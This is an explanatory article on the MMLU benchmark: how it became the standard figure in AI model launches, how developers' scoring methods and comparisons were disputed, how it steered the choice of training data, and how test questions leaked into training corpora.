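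The margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is about ±0.8 points if their errors are independent. It is usually smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. A one-point lead on the full test, or about 140 questions, is therefore probably more than luck, provided that both models went through the same procedure. In a subject with 100 questions, the standard error of an 88% score is 3.2 points and the margin is more than ±6. A one-point lead in that subject is a single question, which is too little to show which model knows the subject better.

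When two developers have tested their own models, differences in how they ran the test usually matter more than sampling error. A one-point gap could come entirely from the prompt, the scoring method or the way of averaging. In Meta's 2024 comparison, with five examples and no written reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.9%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 89.1% and the largest Llama 87.3%. With chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 88.7%, Llama 88.6% and Claude 88.3%, which moved Claude from first to last. Meta also flagged some other figures in the same table because they came from different prompting methods.

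## How MMLU became the headline number in model launches, 2021 to 2024

MMLU had a poor start. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers in language processing expected it to reward memorisation. He thought they also disliked its implication that the study of linguistic understanding had given way to something else. Also, small models scored no better than guessing, so only a few companies had a result worth showing.

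Hendrycks and colleagues kept a table of results alongside their code and invited developers to add their models. The highest score in the table is 67.5%, by DeepMind's Chinchilla, and no model listed is from after 2022. By then developers were publishing MMLU scores in their own announcements, though some gave the number much more attention than others. Later models have passed all the scores below.

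| Date | Developer and model | Score (%) | Testing method | Place in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | DeepMind, Gopher | 60.0 | 5-shot | The only chart of test results |
| Mar 2022 | DeepMind, Chinchilla | 67.5 | 5-shot | "Highlight" of the paper's abstract |
| Apr 2022 | Google, PaLM | 69.3 | 5-shot | Absent from the launch post |
| Nov 2022 | Google, Flan-U-PaLM | 75.4 | Chain of thought with voting | One of four test suites, and the one with a stated record |
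| Feb 2023 | Meta, LLaMA 65B | 63.4 | 5-shot | A short section of the paper |
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 86.4 | 5-shot | First row of the benchmark table |
| Jul 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 70B | 68.9 | 5-shot | First row of the benchmark table |
| Sep 2023 | Mistral, Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 5-shot | Basis of a comparison of running costs |
| Dec 2023 | Google, Gemini Ultra | 90.0 | 32 chains of thought | Lead claim |
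| Mar 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 5-shot | First row of the benchmark table |
| Apr 2024 | Meta, Llama 3 70B (chat version) | 82.0 | 5-shot | First row of the benchmark table |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o | 88.7 | Chain of thought, no examples | One of six benchmarks in a chart |

### From Gopher to GPT-4

DeepMind, Google's London AI lab, announced the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on December 8, 2021, 15 months after MMLU's release. The only chart of test results in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) showed MMLU scores by category for GPT-3, UnifiedQA, Gopher and human experts, so DeepMind was already treating the rough 2020 estimate of expert performance as the level to reach.

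The full paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), reported that Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, against GPT-3's 43.9%, and described this as almost halving the gap to human experts. The gap fell by only about a third, from 45.9 points to 29.8. The paper also reported that Gopher's confidence matched its accuracy on MMLU, unlike GPT-3's, but the launch chart showed only accuracy.

Three months later MMLU became the main evidence for a claim about how to train models. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they used. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and the only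 score in the abstract was its 67.5% on MMLU, 7.5 points above Gopher's. Because both models used the same amount of computing, the difference was good evidence for training smaller models on more text.

Google's researchers, who then worked separately from DeepMind, preferred other tests. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, April 2022) announced a model with 540 billion parameters and did not mention MMLU, although PaLM's MMLU score of 69.3% was higher than Chinchilla's. It led with PaLM's results on 29 English tasks, 28 of which PaLM did better on than earlier large models, and on BIG-bench, a new collection of more than 150 tasks. BIG-bench could plausibly have become the standard at that point.

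MMLU became more prominent at Google later that year. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reported 70.7% for U-PaLM, a version of PaLM with a little extra training. Google then fine-tuned U-PaLM on more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions and called the result Flan-U-PaLM. Wei and Tay evaluated it on four sets of tests in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (2022) but announced a record on only one, MMLU, with a score of 75.4%. This score used chain of thought and voting, which may account for part of the gain.

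MMLU was a weak point for Meta's first LLaMA model, released in February 2023. *LLaMA* (2023) acknowledged that the largest version scored a few points below Chinchilla and PaLM, and suggested that it had been trained on too few books. Its training data included 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while its rivals used as much as two terabytes of books.

GPT-4 followed in March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) emphasized real exams most, especially a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers. But MMLU was the only benchmark named in the introduction, where OpenAI also described results on translated versions, and it came first in the table of benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and 75.2% for the best earlier result.

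OpenAI also declined to reveal GPT-4's size, training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Earlier announcements had advertised size, and Google even put PaLM's 540 billion parameters in the title of its post. Once a leading developer kept that number secret, outsiders needed another way to rank models. Test scores were the obvious substitute, so the secrecy probably raised MMLU's prominence as much as the score itself did.

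### Open models and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Developers of open models, which anyone can download, were also competing on MMLU by early 2023. In *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, Tay promoted a 20-billion-parameter Google model as the best open model on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks.

Hugging Face opened its Open LLM Leaderboard that spring. At first it ranked models by their average score on four tests: MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face ran the tests on its own computers. A student who had fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA could therefore get a free MMLU score from the same program that tested every other model on the leaderboard. The average gave the four tests equal weight, but OpenAI put MMLU first, so readers could compare a small open model's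 MMLU score with GPT-4's. That comparison was risky because the two scores came from different programs, and the leaderboard's low result for LLaMA soon caused confusion.

By July 2024, Hugging Face had recorded more than 100 million downloads of the MMLU dataset. Testing programs often fetch the files automatically, so the download count better reflects how often people ran the test than how many people used it.

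Meta put MMLU first in its table for Llama 2 in July 2023, five months after treating it as one test among many. Meta reported a score of 68.9% for the largest version. Google later listed the model at 68.0%, a figure Meta had adjusted to account for test questions in the training data.

### Price against quality

Mistral, a French start-up, used MMLU in September 2023 to argue that its first model was cheap to run. Mistral 7B has about 7 billion parameters and scored 60.1%. The company calculated that a Llama 2 model would have to be more than three times as large to match that score. A smaller model needs less memory and answers faster, which makes it cheaper to run.

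Developers soon presented MMLU scores alongside cost. When Mistral launched Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024, it plotted MMLU scores against the number of parameters each model used per token, which largely determines the cost of running a model. In July, OpenAI announced GPT-4o mini with an MMLU score of 82% and a price of 15 cents per million input tokens.

In November 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used MMLU to measure how quickly language models were getting cheaper. It tracked the lowest price of a model that scored at least 42, roughly GPT-3's level. That price had fallen from $60 per million tokens in late 2021 to $0.06, a factor of 1,000 in three years.

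The fall is too large to be an artefact of the test, but such charts are less reliable for comparing two current models. On these charts, models with equal MMLU scores count as equally good, which rewards developers for making small models that do better on exams than on anything else. The scores also often came from the developers, who tested their models in different ways.

### Gemini Ultra and the 90% claim

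Google announced Gemini on December 6, 2023, nine months after GPT-4. In *Introducing Gemini* (2023), Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that Ultra, the largest version, was "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU", with a score of 90.0%. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, called MMLU the "industry standard benchmark", according to Gizmodo. Google's product page listed scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. Google acknowledged in a footnote that the earlier models had used different prompting techniques.

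The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, described the method behind the 90%:

1. The model writes 32 chains of thought for a question, each with an answer.
2. The program counts the answers. If a large enough share of them agree, it takes the most common one.
3. If too few agree, the program ignores all 32 and uses the answer that the model gives directly, without written reasoning.

Google called this "uncertainty-routed" chain of thought. It set the required share separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions. The idea was that a model whose attempts contradict each other may be better off with its first answer. The report gave results for several methods, in percent:

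| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, as each developer reported | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Direct answer, in Google's comparison of methods | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Vote among 32 chains of thought | 85.0 | about 87 |
| Vote, or direct answer if too few agree | 90.0 | 87.3 |

Written reasoning and voting raised Ultra's score by only one point, and using the direct answer instead when the 32 attempts disagreed added another five. The two methods must therefore have failed on different questions. Voting must have answered about 840 more of the test's 14,042 questions correctly than the direct method when the attempts mostly agreed, adding six points to the overall score, but about 700 fewer when they disagreed, a loss of five points.

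This is hard to reconcile with the launch post, in which Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the new approach let Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions" instead of relying on its first impression. The difficult questions are presumably the ones on which the 32 attempts disagreed, and on those the program went back to the first impression because it was more often right. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from the rule, since voting alone had already given it the full improvement.

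The claim that Ultra beat human experts was weaker still. Ultra's unrounded score was 90.04%, which is 0.24 points above the expert figure. That is about 34 questions, and slightly less than the standard error of the score. The expert figure was also an estimate based partly on guesswork. When Ultra was given five examples and answered without written reasoning, it scored about six points below that figure. Google could fairly reply that people reason during exams too, so models should be allowed to. Even so, the result showed at most that Ultra roughly matched an uncertain estimate of expert performance.

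The comparison with GPT-4 drew the most criticism. In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, published on Hugging Face, patrickvonplaten listed four benchmarks on which Google had reported both models in comparable set-ups. Gemini Ultra was ahead by half a point or less on two, and behind by 2.7 points on MMLU and 7.5 on HellaSwag. He concluded that Gemini was "not really" better. Analytics India Magazine quoted a critic who said Google had invented a method to claim a win and that GPT-4 was still the better model.

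Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, pointed to the technical report, where Ultra led GPT-4 by 90.0% to 87.3% when both used the same 32-sample method. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* accepted this but noted that GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with five examples. Each model was ahead by about 2.7 points under one method, so MMLU did not settle which was better. Google had compared Ultra's higher score, 90.0%, with GPT-4's lower one, 86.4%. It disclosed the difference in methods in its technical report, but far more people would have seen the launch post and the product page.

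Two other things made readers suspicious. Google had released a video that appeared to show Gemini responding to speech and drawings in real time, then acknowledged that it had shortened the exchanges and meant the video as an illustration. Google also hadn't released Ultra yet, so nobody outside the company could check the score.

Outsiders could test the medium-sized version, Gemini Pro, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did so within weeks in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023). Pro scored about 65% with five examples, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at 67.8% and Mistral's open model Mixtral at 68.8%. Google had reported 71.8% for Pro. The gap was wider with chain of thought, where Pro scored 60.6% and Google had reported 79.1%, according to The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study*, though Google's figure came from its routing method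 with eight samples. Some of the shortfall arose because safety filters stopped Pro from answering certain questions, and the researchers marked those as wrong.

### The launches of 2024

Developers kept using MMLU after the Gemini episode. Anthropic put it first in the table for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, with 86.8% against GPT-4's 86.4%, a difference of about 56 questions. That July, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who works on evaluating models, examined this and other comparisons in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* Chan pointed out that the GPT-4 figure was a year old and came from the original model. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, for which it later published a score of 86.5%. Chan thought Claude 3 was probably slightly better than GPT-4, but based this on using the models.

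In April, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used MMLU like a unit of measurement when he said that the latest Llama model was "already around 82 MMLU", according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024).

In May OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7%. OpenAI noted in the chart's caption that GPT-4o had used chain of thought, but didn't mention that the other models in the chart had not. Chan reported that GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the method used for the other models, which cuts its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. Google had been criticised for the same kind of mismatch five months earlier.

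### Why MMLU won over its rivals

Almost everyone who reports an MMLU result gives the average for the whole test, so each model gets a single number. BIG-bench was newer and broader, but its size made its results awkward to quote. Narang and Chowdhery could compare PaLM with Gopher and Chinchilla only on the 58 tasks for which all three had results, and a developer who selected different tasks would get an average that wasn't comparable with theirs.

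An average score is convenient, but it doesn't show what a model is good at. Chan compared PaLM, which scored just under 70% on MMLU, with an early GPT-3.5 model that scored 65%. PaLM was better in most categories but substantially worse at coding and mathematics. By 2024 most people considered the GPT-3.5 model more useful, partly because it benefited from chain of thought and PaLM often did not.

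OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of the GPT-4 report. As a result, competitors had no BIG-bench score to beat from GPT-4, a major launch of 2023.

MMLU was also easy to score, which helped. Chan argued that a standard benchmark has to be easy to run and reproduce, which favours multiple-choice questions even though people mostly use models to write. Hugging Face could not have tested the many models submitted to it without tests that were easy to score. But this can't explain why MMLU became the standard instead of HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, or ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Those tests are also multiple-choice and were on the same leaderboard.

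MMLU had an advantage over HellaSwag and ARC because it was harder. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and 96.3% on ARC, which left later models less than five points to gain on either, compared with 13.6 on MMLU. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 also looked bigger on MMLU, at 16 points against 10 on HellaSwag and 11 on ARC. In relative terms, MMLU showed the smallest improvement. GPT-4 made about a quarter as many mistakes as GPT-3.5 on ARC, a third as many on HellaSwag and just under half as many on MMLU. But launch charts show points, so each new model's improvement looked largest on MMLU.

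Most readers also understand exams. They can make some sense of a score on law and medicine questions, but few could say what it means to be good at choosing the end of a sentence. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that Elon Musk had described MMLU as a test of undergraduate-level knowledge and skill, which Hendrycks thought was roughly right. MMLU also had an estimate of expert performance that companies could try to beat. No model passed it until the end of 2023, so passing it was worth announcing. BIG-bench had a human baseline too, but it was the average score of the people who attempted the tasks, and PaLM had passed it by April 2022.

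A test needed more than familiar exam questions to become the standard. In April 2023, Microsoft researchers released AGIEval, which used questions from the SAT, the American law school admission test and China's university entrance exam. It had much of the same appeal as MMLU, and Meta included it in the results for Llama 2. But it appeared a month after GPT-4, when developers already had two years of MMLU scores to compare their models against.

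Those earlier scores made it hard for a developer to leave MMLU out. In the table of text benchmarks in Google's Gemini report, only MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, have scores for all nine models, which came from six companies. Chan observed in 2024 that developers rarely launched a leading model without an MMLU score. Google said MMLU had been a "defacto measure of progress" since 2020, although its PaLM announcement had left it out. Google may have picked up the habit of reporting MMLU partly through DeepMind, since Sebastian Borgeaud, second author of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, helped lead Gemini's text work.

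MMLU's last advantage was that it came out just as the largest models began to score above chance. Over the next two and a half years, developers made models larger, trained them on more text and taught them to follow instructions. The best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 with few-shot prompts to 86.4% for GPT-4, and every major step was visible on the same scale. After that the leading scores hardly moved. In Chan's figures for models tested without chain of thought, the best score rose only 0.8 points between March 2023 and May 2024, so companies were advertising MMLU most heavily when it was least able to distinguish their best models. In September 2024, Hendrycks said this was because nobody had yet trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4. He expected a model with ten times the computing power to pass 90%, and thought MMLU would then stop being a useful guide to the most advanced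 models.

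## How developers used MMLU to choose training data and methods

Developers also used MMLU to decide which text to train a model on. Pretraining a large model costs too much to repeat for every candidate dataset, so a team trains several small models that are identical except for their data, tests them on MMLU and other benchmarks, and trains the large model on the data that produced the best scores. Companies mostly keep this work secret, but two open projects published theirs in June 2024.

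### FineWeb-Edu

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A Hugging Face team cleaned 96 snapshots of it to make FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, and then selected the educational pages to make FineWeb-Edu. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 70 test models, each with 1.71 billion parameters. The team usually trained two models on each version of the data and averaged the results on eight benchmarks, including MMLU. They chose benchmarks on which small models beat guessing, improved steadily during training and scored about the same when trained on different random samples of the data.

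The educational filter worked in three steps:

1. Meta's Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages.
2. The team trained a small classifier to imitate these ratings and ran it on all of FineWeb.
3. They tried several cut-offs and kept pages with a rating of at least 3. This gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, and other tests, such as HellaSwag.

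The filter used to create FineWeb-Edu kept 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original dataset. In test models trained on 350 billion tokens, filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next best open dataset needed about 300 billion to match it.

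Benchmarks influenced FineWeb-Edu's filter mainly through the choice of cut-off. The filter reduced the share of pages on business, finance and law, although Professional Law is MMLU's largest subject, so it didn't simply copy the test's subjects. Other developers have since used FineWeb-Edu to train their own models, including the one described in *EngGPT2* (2026).

### DataComp-LM

DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a competition in selecting training data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) released 240 trillion tokens of web text for participants to filter. Everyone trains a model with the same recipe, at one of five scales from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tests it on 53 tasks. The main measures of a dataset's quality are the model's 5-shot accuracy on MMLU, its average on 22 of the tasks and its average on all 53. The organisers noted that MMLU was widely used to compare leading models.

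The organisers built their own dataset using a simple classifier trained to tell good examples from ordinary web pages. Earlier teams had used Wikipedia or books as the good examples. Li and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written instructions and answers for training chatbots, and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples are mostly questions and answers. The classifier therefore favoured web pages that resembled answers to questions, and the team kept the 10% of pages it scored highest.

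This choice beat the nearest alternative by 3.5 points on the 22-task average. With more training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, depending on the details of the filter. The team's final model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and scored 63.7%, close to the 66.2% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much computing to train. Small models have since improved a great deal. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored between 77% and 85% on MMLU's four groups of subjects, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI.

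Li and colleagues also compared their dataset, DCLM, with FineWeb-Edu. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face found the reverse when choosing data for the model of that name. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models, trained on 350 billion tokens, scored 37.5% with FineWeb-Edu and 35.5% with DCLM. DCLM did better on HellaSwag, so they combined 60% FineWeb-Edu with 40% DCLM, which scored 37.0% on MMLU and nearly matched DCLM on HellaSwag. They adjusted the mixture during the main run based on benchmark results, because the run cost about $250,000 and they could not afford several.

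### Scores near chance in small runs

The two comparisons probably disagree because the teams asked MMLU's questions in different formats. In the standard format, small models can't pick the right letter even when they know the answer.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on standard MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They averaged 37.5% with cloze scoring, which scores the text of each answer instead of its letter.

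The team also measured how steadily the scores rose during training, with 1 meaning every checkpoint beat the one before and 0 meaning no trend. Standard MMLU scored 0.09 and the cloze version 0.95. A developer who used standard MMLU to compare two datasets at this scale would therefore mostly be measuring noise.

The standard format becomes more useful later in training. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model, its standard score jumped at about 800 billion tokens and then stayed above its cloze score. The two scores had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models, so cloze results from a small run give some indication of how a large model will do on the standard test. Madaan and colleagues recommended the cloze format for comparing pretraining data.

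Models seem to learn to pick the letter of the right answer separately from learning the facts being tested. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked individual facts through a model's training. The model became competent at completing sentences with them after 70,000 training steps and at answering multiple-choice questions about them after 99,000. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) notes that SmolLM2 did not beat guessing in the lettered format until it had trained on 6 trillion tokens.

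The Hugging Face scores of 33% to 37%, from models of similar size with far less training, almost certainly came from a cloze-style format, while Li and colleagues used the standard format. DCLM's question-and-answer pages may have taught models to handle lettered options sooner without teaching them more facts. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the models also differed in size and training.

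In its small experiments, the Olmo 3 team replaced accuracy with a measure of how little probability a model gives the correct answer. The measure is the negative logarithm of that probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It can improve gradually even while the model still chooses the wrong letter.

### Choosing data to match a benchmark

The developers of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM targeted benchmarks indirectly, by trial and error. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, describes a direct method. The team scored 10 million web pages by their similarity to practice questions from a benchmark, trained a classifier to predict that score for all other pages, and kept the top 10%.

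The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text. The model trained on pages selected to match MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag, while the one trained on pages selected to match HellaSwag scored 28.7% on MMLU and 61.5% on HellaSwag. The team also selected data to match ten popular benchmarks together, including MMLU. The resulting model did best on those ten but averaged 44.2% on 39 other tests, compared with 46.3% for a model trained on data selected with DCLM's filter.

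In a longer run, DCLM's filter did about as well on MMLU as the direct method, scoring 63.1% against 62.6%. Li and colleagues had tested many candidate filters against benchmarks, which may have led them to one that suited MMLU about as well as a filter chosen using its practice questions would have.

### Exam practice

Teams also trained models on tasks that resemble exams. Google's Flan project was an early example of instruction tuning, or fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. It produced Flan-U-PaLM, which set an MMLU record in 2022 with the help of chain of thought and voting. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), Google had excluded MMLU and 44 related tasks from the training. The record therefore probably didn't come from practice on MMLU's questions, but the other tasks could still have taught the model how to respond to a question.

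Developers later moved such material into pretraining, usually near the end, where a small dataset isn't swamped by trillions of tokens of web text. Olmo 3, for example, trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly natural text and then on 100 billion tokens that included general-knowledge questions and instructions.

Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU with extra training questions taken from other multiple-choice benchmarks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how Nvidia used one AI model to write similar questions and another to answer each one several times with an explanation. Nvidia kept the answers that agreed with the majority, which gave 3.5 million questions "in MMLU style". It also generated questions on microeconomics, macroeconomics, econometrics and formal logic, all MMLU subjects.

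Nvidia measured only a tiny benefit. It continued training a nearly finished model on 100 billion tokens, including 1 billion from the new questions, and the model's MMLU score rose from 77.22% to 77.51%. That gain is about 41 questions, less than the standard error of either score. The model had already been trained on 24.9 trillion tokens, so it probably had little left to learn about the format.

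Weaker models can gain much more at this stage, but the exam format isn't necessarily the cause. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that 10 billion tokens of extra training raised Steerling-8B's MMLU score from 29.8% to 37.6% with ordinary web text and mathematics, and to 37.0% with question-and-answer versions of web pages instead.

The developers of Gamayun, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, openly trained it to answer multiple-choice questions. They had only enough money to pretrain it on 2.6 trillion tokens, too few for it to learn by itself to answer with a letter, so they generated four-option questions from FineWeb-Edu pages for it to practise on after pretraining. They used only pages that were already in the pretraining data, because new facts at that stage can make a model more likely to invent things. Any gain from the questions should therefore come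 mostly from format and recall, not new knowledge.

### Older and newer models after equal practice

By 2024 developers had prepared some models for MMLU far more than others, which made the models' scores hard to compare. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, called such preparation "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about a test during training, except training on the test's own questions. Examples include adding exam-like questions and choosing data by benchmark score, as Google did for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3. The researchers considered the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and set out to measure its effect.

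They tested 56 base models, which had been pretrained but not turned into chatbots, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. To compare the groups fairly they had to allow for computing power, which they estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They then fitted this equation:

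score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing and C is the computing power. The constant c marks the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast scores rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same computing power. This lead was more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the mathematics test GSM8K.

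Next they fine-tuned every model on the same questions. For MMLU, they used three passes through the roughly 100,000 extra training questions that Nvidia later drew on. Older models improved a lot, and some that had scored at chance level gained more than ten points, while newer models improved little. After this training, the newer models' lead on both MMLU and GSM8K was small and not statistically significant.

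Some improvement remained. When the researchers also compared the best scores at each level of computing power before and after November 2023, the improvement was about a sixth of its apparent size. The result concerns only models with equal computing power, and developers kept using more. Newer models were also often smaller and trained on more text, which makes them cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which had used similar computing power.

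In a second experiment, the researchers used only older models and fine-tuned copies of them on the practice questions. The copies outscored the originals by about as much as newer models had outscored older ones. When both groups then received the full practice, the lead vanished. This makes it less likely that the first result was due to which models happened to fall on each side of the date.

Giving every model the same practice also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU, and one moved by 16. Before practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, and Pythia models of every size scored no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families had about the same scores for a given amount of computing power.

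The "emergence" in the paper's title refers to the sudden jump above chance that Hendrycks and colleagues saw in the largest GPT-3. Without practice questions, older models began to beat guessing at about 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly the amount used for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat guessing at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the amount used for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. At least part of the jump therefore came from the test's format.

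Training on these questions doesn't help every model, however. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that two 600-million-parameter models still scored 24.0% and 25.6% after training on about 40,000 of them. Each had used about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the six-times formula, just below that threshold.

### Knowledge, format or leaked questions

A newer model can score higher on MMLU because it knows more, is more familiar with the format, or saw MMLU's questions in training. Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues help separate these explanations, because each implies something different about the newer models' lead.

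| Experiment | If newer models know more | If they are better at the format | If they saw MMLU's questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score MMLU in cloze form | Lead remains | Lead disappears | Lead probably remains | Disappeared |
| Rewrite ARC and HellaSwag with lettered options | Lead in both versions | Lead only with letters | No lead in either version | Lead only with letters |
| Give all models equal practice | Lead remains | Lead disappears | Lead remains | Disappeared |

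All three results support familiarity with the format as the explanation. The second is the best evidence against leaked questions, because seeing MMLU's questions would not explain why a model does better on ARC only when the options have letters. The cloze result is weaker evidence against leaks, because a model could have memorised an answer's letter without its text.

Equal practice probably didn't close the gap by teaching the older models missing knowledge. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the practice questions mostly test reading comprehension, so they contain little of the law or medicine that MMLU covers. Wang and Heckel found the same pattern in mathematics with a different kind of practice. Specialised versions of a Qwen model led the original by 27 points on average, and almost all of that lead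 vanished once every model had practised. However, a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept its advantage.

Li and colleagues tested more directly for leaked questions. They deleted the MMLU questions they could find in DCLM's data and trained a new model, which scored 52.7%, compared with 51.8% for the original. The leaks they found therefore don't explain DCLM's high score, although the search would have missed reworded copies.

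The evidence that better-chosen text adds knowledge is strongest where models never had to choose a letter. FineWeb-Edu's four-point gain was probably measured that way, which suggests that such text does teach small models more of what MMLU covers. DCLM's larger lead in the standard format is harder to interpret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that "higher quality" datasets such as DCLM may owe much of their advantage to text that resembles the test task. Li and colleagues found that models trained on DCLM still improved with instruction tuning, so the filtered text had not already given them all the benefit of practice on such tasks. Neither team compared the MMLU scores of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu models after equal practice, which would show how much of DCLM's lead is knowledge.

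## Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well on MMLU because of contamination, the presence of a test's questions, or close copies of them, in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of it in GPT-3 in 2020. They reasoned that a model that had memorised a question would predict its text easily and also answer it correctly, so if memorisation were common, GPT-3 should have scored highest in the subjects whose questions it predicted most easily. Across the 57 subjects, predictability and accuracy were negatively correlated, at −0.43 without solved examples and −0.56 with them. The team concluded that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions.

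This check could detect only widespread memorisation. If GPT-3 had memorised five questions in a subject with 100, the subject's average would barely have changed. Subjects also differ in how predictable their wording is for reasons unrelated to memory, which could hide a small effect. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before MMLU existed, so its training data could have included the original exams but not the finished dataset. The training data for later models could have included both.

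### How the questions spread

The questions were on free websites before MMLU existed. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that most came from PDFs or from sites with the answers on a separate page, and they promised to list the sources so that developers could avoid them. But they also published the test and its answer key.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of text and looked up 1,000 MMLU questions. They split each question into overlapping 50-character strings and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the text. By this measure, 13.2% of the questions were in the Pile, an open training dataset with text up to 2020, and 27.7% were in DCLM, which has text up to 2022. Two snapshots of the web from early 2025 contained 13.5% and 9.0%. The matches in the Pile probably come mostly from the original exams,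 since MMLU was still new when the Pile was compiled.

One MMLU question asks what happens when a company extends its credit period from 30 to 60 days. Xu and colleagues found it on a web page with the same four options, followed by "Ans: A". Across all the benchmarks they searched, 83% of the contaminated questions in DCLM appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format, and 11% appeared without an answer. If MMLU is typical of these benchmarks, having the answers on separate pages did little to keep them from appearing with the questions.

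Benchmark questions also spread through online quizzes and through papers and blog posts that quote them as examples. OpenAI has published professional translations of MMLU, and instruction-tuning datasets contain reworded versions of some questions.

### Matching word sequences

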